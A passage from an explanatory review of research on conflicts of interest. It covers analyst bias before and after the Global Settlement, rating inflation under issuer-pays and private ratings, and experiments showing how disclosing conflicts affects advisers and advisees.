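*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) used this overlap to compare two groups of banks. The general rules applied to every bank, but only twelve had also gone through the investigation and settlement. If favouritism fell by the same amount everywhere, the general rules or the end of the boom could explain it. If it fell further at the twelve, the settlement probably had an effect of its own.

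Corwin and his co-authors compared each recommendation issued between 1998 and 2009 with the median recommendation on the same share, to measure how much more favourable affiliated analysts were. Most earlier researchers had counted analysts as affiliated mainly when their bank had sold the company's shares. Corwin and his co-authors also counted those whose bank had sold the company's bonds or advised it on a merger. Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were biased both at the twelve banks that settled and at the other large banks. Afterwards, the bias at the twelve fell by as much as 81%, according to Larocque, and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other large banks, where affiliated analysts still gave more positive recommendations and fewer negative ones.

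The remaining bias at the twelve banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Analysts hired later showed none, whereas at banks outside the settlement, new analysts were as biased as old ones. If the new rules had only changed the rewards for flattery, old and new staff at the twelve banks should have responded in much the same way. The difference suggests that these banks began to hire or train people differently, and it fits the finding that some individuals are persistently biased.

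Larocque attributes the improvement to the greater harm that biased research would do to banks that regulators had already investigated and punished. The settlement raised both the chance of detection and the loss that would follow, which are two terms in the condition for reputation to deter exaggeration. But the twelve banks received barriers, pay rules, fines and humiliating publicity together, so the study gives some evidence that the package worked but can't show which parts mattered.

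Evidence from mergers is less clear. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (Wu, Wilson and Wu, 2015) reports mixed results on analysts' optimism in the 90 days before a deal is announced.

### Forecasts improved everywhere

Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, studied annual earnings forecasts for about 7,300 companies between 1996 and 2006. Before Reg FD, forecasts exceeded actual earnings per share by an average of 1.72% of the share price. After the settlement, they exceeded them by 0.41%. For a $50 share, the average overestimate fell from 86 cents to about 20 cents. The median error in forecasts for 2004 to 2006 was close to zero.

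Part of the change could reflect the economy, since forecasts look less optimistic when profits turn out well. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri allowed for economic growth and the characteristics of companies and analysts, and still found bias 0.24 percentage points lower after Reg FD than before it, and 0.96 points lower after the settlement. The improvement was the same at the twelve banks as elsewhere.

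That last finding seems to conflict with that of Corwin and his co-authors because the two studies measured different things. Corwin's team compared each recommendation with the median for the same share, so their measure would not change if every analyst covering a company became equally more cautious. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri compared forecasts with actual earnings, which captures a general change in optimism but shows little about favours to particular clients. Both results can be true if the whole profession became less optimistic while the extra favour to clients disappeared only at the twelve banks.

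The claims also differed. Investment banking had never biased forecasts much. Even before the reforms, forecasts from the twelve banks were slightly less biased than those from other firms, by 0.04% of the share price. The settlement therefore had little of this bias to remove, and something else must explain much of the general decline. Analysts elsewhere may have feared that they would be investigated next, as Hovakimian and Saenyasiri suggest, or may have stopped expecting optimism to win them a job at a larger bank. The general rules may also have worked better on forecasts than on recommendations. The change in mood after the boom probably contributed too, since the proportion of "buy" recommendations had begun to fall in mid-2000, more than two years before the settlement. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri say that nobody can separate the effects of rules introduced so close together.

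### Less bias did not always mean more accuracy

Analysts' forecasts became less optimistic after Reg FD, but they may also have become less accurate. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri found less bias, but the studies of accuracy that they cite found either no change or a decline. Agrawal, Chadha and Chen (2006) were among those who found a decline. This is probably because the private briefings that Reg FD abolished had given analysts real information as well as a motive to flatter company executives.

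The settlement may have had a similar drawback, because ending the use of deal fees to pay for research made analysts less valuable to their banks. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (Horton, Serafeim and Wu, 2017) cites estimates that investment banks cut research spending by more than 40% from its 2000 level, reduced the number of analysts by 15% to 20% and lowered their pay by a third or more. Since 2000 was the height of the boom, some of these cuts would have come anyway. A doctoral dissertation, *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2016), attributes the departure of many "all-star" analysts, whom professional investors had voted the best in their industries, to the pay rule.

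Recommendations may have improved even if forecasts got worse. Agrawal and Chen describe a study by Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach (2009), which found that affiliated analysts' recommendations became less optimistic and more informative after the reforms. That would make sense if recommendations had been the most distorted. Removing a large bias can improve a claim even when the analyst knows slightly less, but when a forecast has little bias to remove, poorer information is more likely to make it worse overall.

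### Flattering a future employer

Rules that address one source of pressure on analysts can leave another in place, or even strengthen it. Horton and colleagues studied analysts who cover banks. Only some of these banks have research departments and might one day hire the analysts. Analysts therefore have a personal reason to please those banks, unrelated to winning deals for their current employer.

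Horton and colleagues compared forecasts that the same analysts made between 1999 and 2006 for banks that might hire them and for other banks. They left out analysts at the most prestigious firms, whom they assumed had less need to impress anyone, and used them as a benchmark. For banks that might hire them, the other analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last was relatively pessimistic. This made the bank look promising early in the year and then let it announce results that beat expectations. Analysts who ended the year on a low forecast for such a bank were more likely to move to a more prestigious firm.

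The pattern grew stronger after the settlement. Horton and colleagues expected that job cuts might either strengthen or weaken it, since analysts worried about keeping their jobs could also become more careful. They concluded that scarcer jobs had made it more tempting to please possible employers. Less competition among analysts could have produced the same change, because fewer rivals could expose a biased forecast, but the pattern also held for companies that had not lost coverage.

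This finding is compatible with the general fall in bias. Banks are a small part of the market, and a forecast that is too high in January and too low in December may barely affect an annual average. The finding also helps explain why separating analysts from bankers could not fully remove bias. Separation could stop a banker from pressing an analyst for a better rating, but it did not address the influence of analysts' job prospects, and it left the incentive to generate trades largely in place.

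### The end of the settlement

On 5 December 2025 the SEC (2025) agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, and a federal court in New York later approved. The settlement had always provided for general rules to replace it, and a court had already loosened it in 2010. When the banks asked to be released, they relied on Rule 2241, which covers research analysts. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves under SEC supervision, adopted that rule in 2015.

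The arguments for releasing the banks from the settlement included fairness and cost. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) quotes SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda calling the requirements "outdated and costly". In the text published by Mondo Visione, Uyeda also objected that they came from an enforcement case and had never gone through public consultation. Markets Media reported the argument that the settlement had discouraged research on small and medium-sized companies, where investors most need it. Coverage of small companies has shrunk, but the settlement bound only twelve banks and was one of several possible causes.

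FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defended the decision in *Time to Move On*. He was replying to Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, who had warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that analysts might become corrupt again and had stressed the loss of compulsory chaperones. Rule 2241 keeps most of the other protections. Investment bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay. Firms may not base that pay on contributions to investment banking, and analysts may not solicit banking business. Reports must disclose conflicts prominently. Firms must still maintain barriers between research and investment banking, but they can decide when a conversation between the two needs a chaperone.

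The rule goes further than the settlement in some respects. It covers more than 250 other firms, though those that do very little investment banking are exempt from parts of it. It also requires firms to manage any important conflict that affects research, which could include the brokerage incentives that Agrawal and Chen found in long-term forecasts.

Cook's best example concerns a company that planned to sell shares in 2014. FINRA punished several banks covered by the settlement, and an analyst's firm that wasn't, for improperly seeking work on the sale. Cook takes this as proof that the settlement added little. It shows that the settlement's barriers failed to prevent the misconduct, but so did the general rules, which applied to all the firms involved.

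Cook's case is harder to reconcile with the evidence from Corwin and his co-authors, who found that general rules had largely failed to reduce favouritism at large banks outside the settlement. Rule 2241 descends from those rules. Their data end in 2009, six years before FINRA adopted the stronger version, so the newer rule may work better. Cook argues that it does, citing its provisions and enforcement cases. In one of these cases, listed in Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241*, FINRA fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million in 2025 over failures to disclose conflicts in research reports. Enforcement cases show that regulators are checking for violations, but they don't measure how biased the recommendations are.

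The effect of ending the settlement's restrictions depends largely on why the twelve banks changed. Any new habits that a generation of analysts learned may last, but if the banks changed mainly because they feared another scandal, that fear has probably been fading for years, regardless of the restrictions. FINRA is also reviewing its research rules with the industry, so the standard that replaced the settlement may itself change. Anthropic's share sale provides an early case, because Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which helped sell the shares, were among the original ten banks, and their analysts can now cover the company without the settlement's restrictions. If Anthropic disappoints, investors will be able to see whether those analysts are slower to downgrade it than analysts at firms that didn't help sell the shares, though one company can't settle the question.

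## Did ratings become too generous when bond issuers began to pay for them?

Credit rating agencies have a more direct conflict of interest than stock analysts. An analyst's bank hopes to win business from the company under review, while a rating agency usually charges that company for the rating. The agencies used to charge investors instead. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Economists can use the years between to compare an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors.

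### When only Moody's charged issuers

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

| Bonds issued | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | Ratings of the same bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to mid-1974 | Issuers | Investors | Moody's higher on average |
| Mid-1974 to 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | No difference on average |

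The economy and the mix of borrowers were also changing around 1974, so S&P's ratings alone would have been weak evidence about the effect of its switch to issuer payment. Comparing S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bond removes differences between borrowers, as well as anything that affected both agencies, such as a recession. If S&P had simply been stricter by habit, the gap between the two agencies' ratings should have continued after the switch.

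S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees, or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better rating. Some other change at S&P in 1974 could still explain the rise, but a new rating method would more likely have raised ratings across the board.

The effect was modest. Jiang and colleagues estimated that ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, equivalent to S&P raising one bond in five by a full category. The increase lowered the bond's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year ($222,000 in 2010 dollars).

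The higher ratings may still have been accurate. Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's ratings with another agency's, not with the bonds' later performance, so S&P may have been too strict before 1974. *The impact of issuer pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that agencies get more private information from clients who pay them. After the switch, issuer-paid ratings became better and earlier predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones, and companies with more optimistic issuer-paid ratings later earned higher profits.

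Better information could raise ratings on average if agencies tend to be cautious when they know little about a shaky borrower. It is harder to see why better information would raise ratings most where fees were high, unless the issuers who paid most also had the most to reveal. Both explanations may be partly right, since an agency can learn more from its clients and also favour them.

### Structured products before 2008

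The evidence of harm is much stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can be safe even if some of the loans fail. The more of the pool an agency rates AAA, the more the bank can sell at a low interest rate.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs using data from one of the three large agencies. They compared the size of the AAA tranche supported by the agency's main model with the size the agency approved. According to their 2009 draft, the approved tranche was larger in 84% of cases, and the average addition was 12.1% of the CDO.

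The agency exceeded its model's AAA share by the most for the CDOs where that share was smallest. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest modelled shares, the model gave an AAA share of 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest, the agency approved 85.3%, which was almost no higher than the model's figure.

Neither the manager's experience nor protections such as insurance, which can be good reasons to overrule a model, explained the additions. CDOs with larger additions also suffered more downgrades by July 2009, which should not have happened if the additions had reflected sound judgement. The agency also relaxed its default standard. Before April 2007, more than 90% of AAA tranches met only its standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and standards, these tranches would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 CDOs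 would have been worth about $86 billion less.

The figures don't show why the agency did this. Griffin and Tang note that SEC examiners went through more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) comes closer to identifying a motive, finding that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. Efing and Hau allowed for credit risk and for lasting differences between issuers, so the result doesn't simply mean that big issuers sold better securities. This advantage was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom, as the theory of reputation predicts. The working-paper version (Hau and Efing, *Structured Debt Ratings*), which covers European securities, found that it was also especially large for deals with the worst collateral.

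### Competition made ratings worse

An issuer who dislikes one agency's rating can go to another. If agencies don't change their standards in response, the result is shopping, and securities with only one rating should turn out worst, because their issuers may have hidden a second rating. If agencies loosen their standards to keep the client, which economists call catering, even two matching ratings offer little protection.

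*Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. Agencies also raised their ratings above what their models supported when a competitor used more lenient assumptions, which points to catering. Shopping seems to have mattered more for mortgage securities' tranches below AAA. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, cites a study that found much higher losses on those tranches when they had a single rating.

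Competition also affected the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, the third large agency. Badoer, Demiroglu and James note in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that the study measured Fitch's market share industry by industry. According to Herpfer and Maturana, it found that the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings fell as competition from Fitch increased. One explanation is that when a rival takes part of the market, an established agency has less future profit to lose if readers stop trusting it.

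### Loans that cost more after a downgrade

The agencies told Congress that their failed ratings in the financial crisis were for unusually complex products. Herpfer and Maturana tested this defence on much simpler loans. Their data cover 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016, all with interest rates that depended only on the borrower's credit rating.

Disney's 2005 credit line shows how the conflict of interest works. The contract set five possible interest rates, depending on Disney's credit rating. Disney would pay 0.13 percentage points above a benchmark rate if it was rated A+ or A, 0.14 points at A−, and 0.30 points at BBB− or below. A fall from A to BBB− would have cost Disney up to $3.8 million a year. The agency's reason to hesitate before a downgrade therefore varied from one grade to the next, although the client, the loan and the agency stayed the same. Herpfer and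 Maturana could use this variation to separate the effect of the conflict from lasting differences between borrowers.

In an average quarter, agencies downgraded about 2.6% of borrowers. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, agencies were about 25% less likely to downgrade a borrower, and the time between taking out the loan and a downgrade was about 155 days longer.

Several further results suggest that the agencies were protecting clients:

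- They hesitated more when their own rating set the interest rate, either because it was the only one or because it was the better of two.
- The effect was stronger for riskier borrowers, who are especially profitable. In 2020 they accounted for 19% of Moody's corporate ratings but 36% of the revenue from them.
- For loans whose interest depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings, a steeper rise in interest did not make downgrades less likely.

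Borrowers with more to lose from a downgrade might also have been better at hiding bad news. To check this, Herpfer and Maturana looked at oil, gas and mining companies after commodity prices halved in 2014 and 2015, when everyone could see that these businesses were in trouble. The agencies mainly downgraded the companies that had little to lose from it. The sample contains only 16 such downgrades, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but hidden bad news can't easily explain its direction.

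A more sympathetic explanation is that agencies feared that a downgrade could push a weak borrower towards default by raising its interest payments. If so, they should have been most reluctant to downgrade when the borrower would lose its investment-grade status, which many investors require. Herpfer and Maturana found no extra reluctance in those cases.

The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem, since they charged more when the agency had a stronger reason to delay a downgrade. The evidence that later buyers failed to understand it is weaker, because Herpfer and Maturana could find resale prices for only 75 loans. Loans with a high downgrade cost at first traded about 1.3% below the others, but the discount was gone three years later. Banks also held the loans with the lowest downgrade costs for about 470 days before a dealer first quoted a price, and the rest for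 about 200. If banks can sell the affected loans to less careful buyers, they have little reason to press the agencies for stricter ratings.

### Fines that did not change the ratings

S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle US government claims over its ratings of structured products before the crisis. Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay $864 million. Both admitted that they had not followed their own standards and promised to improve.

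Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that agencies became more willing to make costly downgrades after S&P settled. Their data end in December 2016, before Moody's settled, and cover less than two years of S&P's new commitments. Downgrades are also rare, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected over such a short period. But the agencies had faced the threat of lawsuits since the crisis, and their behaviour had not measurably changed after 2008 either.

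Stock analysts' favouritism towards clients did disappear at the ten banks in the Global Settlement, even though S&P alone paid about as much as those banks had paid together. One likely reason for the difference is that the Global Settlement also changed who managed analysts and how banks set their pay, while S&P went on collecting fees from the borrowers it rated. The comparison can't prove this, because S&P's settlement concerned structured products and its managers may have seen no connection with ordinary corporate loans.

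### The case for letting issuers pay

Mandel, who defends the issuer-pays arrangement, argues that its main advantage is that everyone can see the ratings. An agency that sells subscriptions has to keep its ratings from people who haven't paid, but one that charges issuers can publish them for free. Journalists, academics and rival firms can then look for mistakes. Many buyers also insist on ratings from more than one agency, which makes it harder to hide a bad rating.

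Mandel also argues that ratings still separated safer securities from riskier ones in the worst part of the market. He used figures that Moody's and S&P reported to the SEC to calculate how many of the securities in each grade in 2006 had defaulted by 2016.

| Grade in 2006 | Mortgage securities in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
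| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

Within each column, higher grades defaulted less often, so an investor who bought only the top grade did better than one who ignored ratings. But about a fifth of the top-grade securities defaulted, although S&P says that an AAA bond should be able to survive a slump like the Great Depression. Grades also weren't comparable between columns, since high-grade mortgage securities defaulted more often than medium-grade CDOs. Mandel replies that agencies can reasonably be expected to judge only relative risk within a sector. That may be enough for a specialist comparing mortgage securities, but it is not much help to a pension fund whose rules treat a grade as meaning the same thing in every sector.

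Complexity explains part of the failure. Agencies had to estimate how far house prices might fall and how many borrowers would default together, and many people without a conflict of interest got both wrong. Some lenders also supplied poor or fraudulent information about the mortgages. But complexity can't explain why an agency approved larger AAA tranches than its own model supported, or why agencies delayed costly downgrades on ordinary loans.

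Changing who pays may not produce better ratings. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (2025) found that S&P's issuer-paid ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, an agency that charged investors, though Fitch's were less strict. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* blames regulators' reliance on ratings more than who pays for them, as Cole and Cooley do.

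### Private ratings and the insurers who want them high

US life insurers now provide a test of that argument. They have been buying more private credit, meaning loans and bonds that investment firms arrange outside the public markets. In June 2026, for example, Apollo and Blackstone announced a $35 billion private credit package for Anthropic's AI infrastructure. Many such assets have a private letter rating, which only the issuer and selected investors can see. Insurers' holdings with these ratings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, about 12% of their bond portfolios.

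Insurers gain from high ratings on the bonds they hold because regulators use the ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must set aside against losses. In an example from The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, a $100 million bond rated BBB requires about $1.5 million of capital, less than half of what it would require if it were rated BB+ or BB, both below investment grade.

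A 2021 reform made small differences in ratings matter more to insurers. Until then, regulators had required them to hold capital equal to 0.39% of a bond's value for every grade from AAA to A−. The new rules set 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A−. The change was meant to stop insurers from buying the riskiest bonds within each broad group of grades. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the insurers facing the largest increases in required capital bought more privately rated bonds afterwards, especially if they were short of capital.

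Gschossmann and colleagues tested whether private ratings were more generous by comparing bonds that the same company had issued in the same quarter. The capital requirement was about 1.9 percentage points lower for a privately rated bond than for a similar one with a public rating. It also fell when a bond moved from a public rating to a private one. Correcting for inflated private ratings removed about half of the improvement in safety that the reform had appeared to bring to the more exposed insurers' portfolios.

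Buyers also demand higher interest on privately rated bonds, but this is an unreliable measure of rating inflation because the bonds are harder to sell. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) therefore also examines defaults. The extra interest was 1.26 percentage points, equivalent to about three steps on the rating scale. The extra defaults were equivalent to only about one step overall, but about three among investment-grade bonds. Each year, 0.43% of privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted, compared with 0.09% of publicly rated ones. The default estimates are based on only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds.

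Drexler and Polacek also found that market prices predicted defaults where private ratings did not. After they allowed for the interest rate at purchase, having a private rating was no longer associated with more defaults. The insurers apparently knew the real risk, since the bonds they bought paid them for it, while regulators required capital for a smaller risk.

Other evidence points the same way but is disputed. Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. They estimated that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings were accurate. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) work for KBRA, one of the agencies that issue most of the private ratings. They reply that the study counts accounting write-downs, not defaults, and treats a tiny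 write-down the same as a huge one. They add that the capital shortfall is only about half a per cent of the industry's total capital. KBRA has an obvious interest in the answer, but these are fair points about the method.

The studies also disagree about which bonds had inflated ratings. According to Cox and colleagues, the Columbia team's strongest results are for bonds below investment grade. Drexler and Polacek found no inflation in that group, and in their data publicly rated bonds below investment grade defaulted slightly more often than private ones. The difference may come from how each team defined a loss, or from the small number of losses in a fairly calm period.

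Agencies that compete for this business have joined the argument. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulation, reviewed 109 securities and found that private ratings were higher than its own staff's, by an average of 3.01 steps for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The NAIC withdrew its report after the industry protested. Fitch then used the NAIC's figures in a report of its own. KBRA complains that Fitch's report presented Fitch as the better choice while Fitch was trying to enter the market.

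Drexler and Polacek describe insurers as paying for these ratings, so the usual explanation, that agencies favor the borrower who pays, doesn't fit. In the early 1970s, investors paid S&P and got stricter ratings than Moody's gave. Insurers who pay today seem to get more lenient ones, because a high rating now lets them hold less capital. Charging investors removes the incentive to inflate ratings only if those investors want accurate ones. Here the people who most need accuracy are regulators and the policyholders they protect. In 2024 the NAIC gave its staff the power to challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. That power was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA's *Private Credit* reports that the start has been delayed.

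## Does disclosing a conflict of interest make readers better informed?

Regulators rely heavily on disclosure, partly because it is hard to change who pays for an assessment but easy to tell readers who paid. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure or consists only of it.

In theory, readers discount advice when they learn that the adviser profits from one answer. Advisers who expect this have a reason to give up the conflict, because advice that nobody trusts is worth little. Disclosure helps readers only if they can judge how much the conflict has biased the advice, and if disclosure doesn't make the advice worse. The small investors who ignored analysts' affiliations didn't discount the advice, but they may not have noticed the affiliations. Researchers can rule this out in an experiment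 by making sure that people see the disclosure.

### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of coins in jars with help from an adviser. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full design. The 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon students. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the estimator read before guessing.

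Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error, and nothing for an error of more than $5. Some advisers earned money on the same scale. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. About half of the estimators with conflicted advisers saw a note in large type explaining how the adviser earned money. The rest were not told.

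The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Same interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

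When the conflict was disclosed, advisers suggested values $4 higher than when it was hidden. Estimators discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more, which did not make up for the added exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less, though the fall in earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Disclosure almost eliminated the estimators' bias, with their average guess within two cents of the true average, but it made individual guesses less accurate. People tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice happened to push the average towards the right figure. This weakens the experiment as a test of how well estimators discount inflated advice, because one who sensibly marked it down could end up further from the true value.

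### Why advice gets worse and readers don't fully correct it

Loewenstein and his co-authors give two reasons why disclosure may lead advisers to exaggerate more. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it. The second is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. In a follow-up study, participants judged deliberately misleading advice to be less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. A minority of the advisers who changed their advice toned it down, for fear that obvious exaggeration would leave them with no influence.

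Readers discount claims from conflicted sources too little, partly because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population, then 281 million. Some first saw the figure 422 million and others 141 million. Warning them that the figure came from someone who wanted a high or low answer did not significantly change how much it influenced them.

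### House prices

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested the result again with the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Cain's dissertation describes an experiment of this design with 261 people, in which estimators had more information than a brief look at a jar. They kept the same adviser for four houses, and from the third round they learned the actual price of the previous house, so they had some chance to catch an adviser who exaggerated.

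Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates, compared with about $52,000 for advisers who had to disclose the conflict in their own handwriting. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but still earned over a third less per house than those who didn't know.

In 2019, Sunita Sah published a replication of the main study in Cain and colleagues' 2011 paper. Advisers again gave more biased advice with disclosure, but Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed how much advisees discounted the advice or how accurate they were. When Sah combined the two studies, advisees were still financially worse off with disclosure. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore firmer than the evidence about how advisees respond to it.

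### Following advice that people distrust

Disclosure can also pressure people to do what the adviser wants. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain let members of the public roll one of two dice, each with its own list of prizes. In a trial run, 98% of people preferred die A. Advisers with a conflict of interest got their own roll only if the person they advised chose die B. They met that person face to face and handed over both prize lists with a recommendation. Some also had to write that it was "in my interest that you choose die B".

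When a conflicted adviser recommended die B, 52% of choosers took it if the conflict was undisclosed and 81% if it was disclosed, according to Loewenstein and colleagues' summary (the full paper gives 53% for the first figure). Choosers who read the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing. If they refused, they would knowingly deprive the adviser of a prize and might seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty.

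Sah and colleagues then varied the prizes and how people learned of the conflict. The table shows how many choosers followed a recommendation to take the worse die.

| Version of the experiment | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed | Changed procedure, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 81% | |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% | |
| Outside source disclosed, adviser unaware | | 84% | 52% |
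| The same, repeated | | 92% | 47% |
| Chance to revise the choice in private | 28% | 88% | 50% |
| Choice made in private from the start | 15% | | 59% |

Disclosure by an outside source helped most when the adviser didn't know about it. When the adviser did know, 72% of choosers followed the bad advice. Letting people decide again in private, which worked like a short cooling-off period, also led many to change their minds. But these changes mostly undid harm that disclosure had caused. Even when people chose in private from the start, those who knew about the conflict were much more likely to choose the worse die than those who didn't.

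### A second opinion, or no conflict at all

People in one of Cain and colleagues' experiments took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, but gave it less weight if they also heard from an unconflicted adviser. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only if people received both opinions at the same time and knew which adviser had a conflict, and if the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A critical review that appears months after a product launch would not meet the first condition.

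In the experiments in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), disclosing a conflict of interest reduced exaggeration only when advisers could refuse the conflict. Participants estimated how many dots in a large grid were filled, with advice from someone who knew the answer. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. In the next experiment, advisers chose between pay for an accurate guess and higher pay for a guess that was much too high. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure also cut average exaggeration from 62 dots to 8 and raised the share of advisees who guessed correctly from 14% to 35%.

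Disclosure worked here mainly by changing which conflicts existed. In a third experiment, advisers who accepted the conflict exaggerated by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose it. Rules of this kind may drive out the people who care most about their reputation and barely change how the rest behave. Evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) cites a study of a 2012 federal disclosure law, which found that average payments from drug companies to prescribers hardly changed, while fewer doctors received larger payments.

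### Do these results hold outside the laboratory?

Advisers in most of these experiments had little to lose by exaggerating. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when investors could punish advisers. Koch and Schmidt reported a similar benefit when advisers could build reputations and advisees received feedback. Sah also found a benefit when advisers worked under a strong professional norm of putting clients first.

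Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that lying was too easy to detect in these experiments. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so feedback exposed any adviser whose advice fell outside it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, advisers who gave bad advice always paid a penalty if the investor asked for one. Real doctors and analysts can usually claim that their bad advice was an honest mistake, and they often believe it. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but Church and Kuang concede the point about sanctions.

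In Deck and Tracy's experiment, lying was harder to detect. Investors chose advisers partly by star ratings from other investors, then picked one of two jars of coins. Advisers earned 75 cents for each investor who chose them, and another 50 cents if the investor picked a particular jar. They favoured the jar that paid the bonus only when their conflict of interest was disclosed. They then valued a jar about 52 cents higher if it carried the bonus, and investors became more likely to pick it. Reputation alone seems to have kept the advice honest when there was no disclosure, and disclosure seems to have weakened that effect. The bias was small, since the jars were worth about $18, and in the most cautious analysis it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

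The dice experiments' results probably apply least well to published claims, because someone reading a report alone can reject its claims without disappointing the author. The tendency to exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict may carry over better, since Sah and Loewenstein's advisers did so when they could not avoid the conflict, even though they never met their advisees.

Expert readers also do better than most participants in these experiments. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that after changes in journal policy led medical researchers to disclose conflicts, others cited those researchers' earlier articles less. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) surveyed economists and the American public and found that people placed less value on a paper whose authors had a conflict, especially if the conflict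 involved a private interest.

Readers who discount advice because of a disclosed conflict may still discount it by the wrong amount. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found that people were more willing to replace an adviser who disclosed a conflict, even when the advice was demonstrably good and they had all the information needed to judge it. Honest advisers with conflicts can therefore lose business by disclosing them.

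### Disclosing interests and disclosing evidence

Readers can learn from a statement of interests which way a claim might lean, but they have to guess how far. If the methods and data are available, someone can check the claim. If the estimators in the first experiment could have emptied the jar and counted the coins, the adviser's pay would hardly have mattered. Barrios and colleagues found that restricted access to data also led people to discount a paper substantially, so readers seem to value being able to check a claim even if they won't do it themselves.

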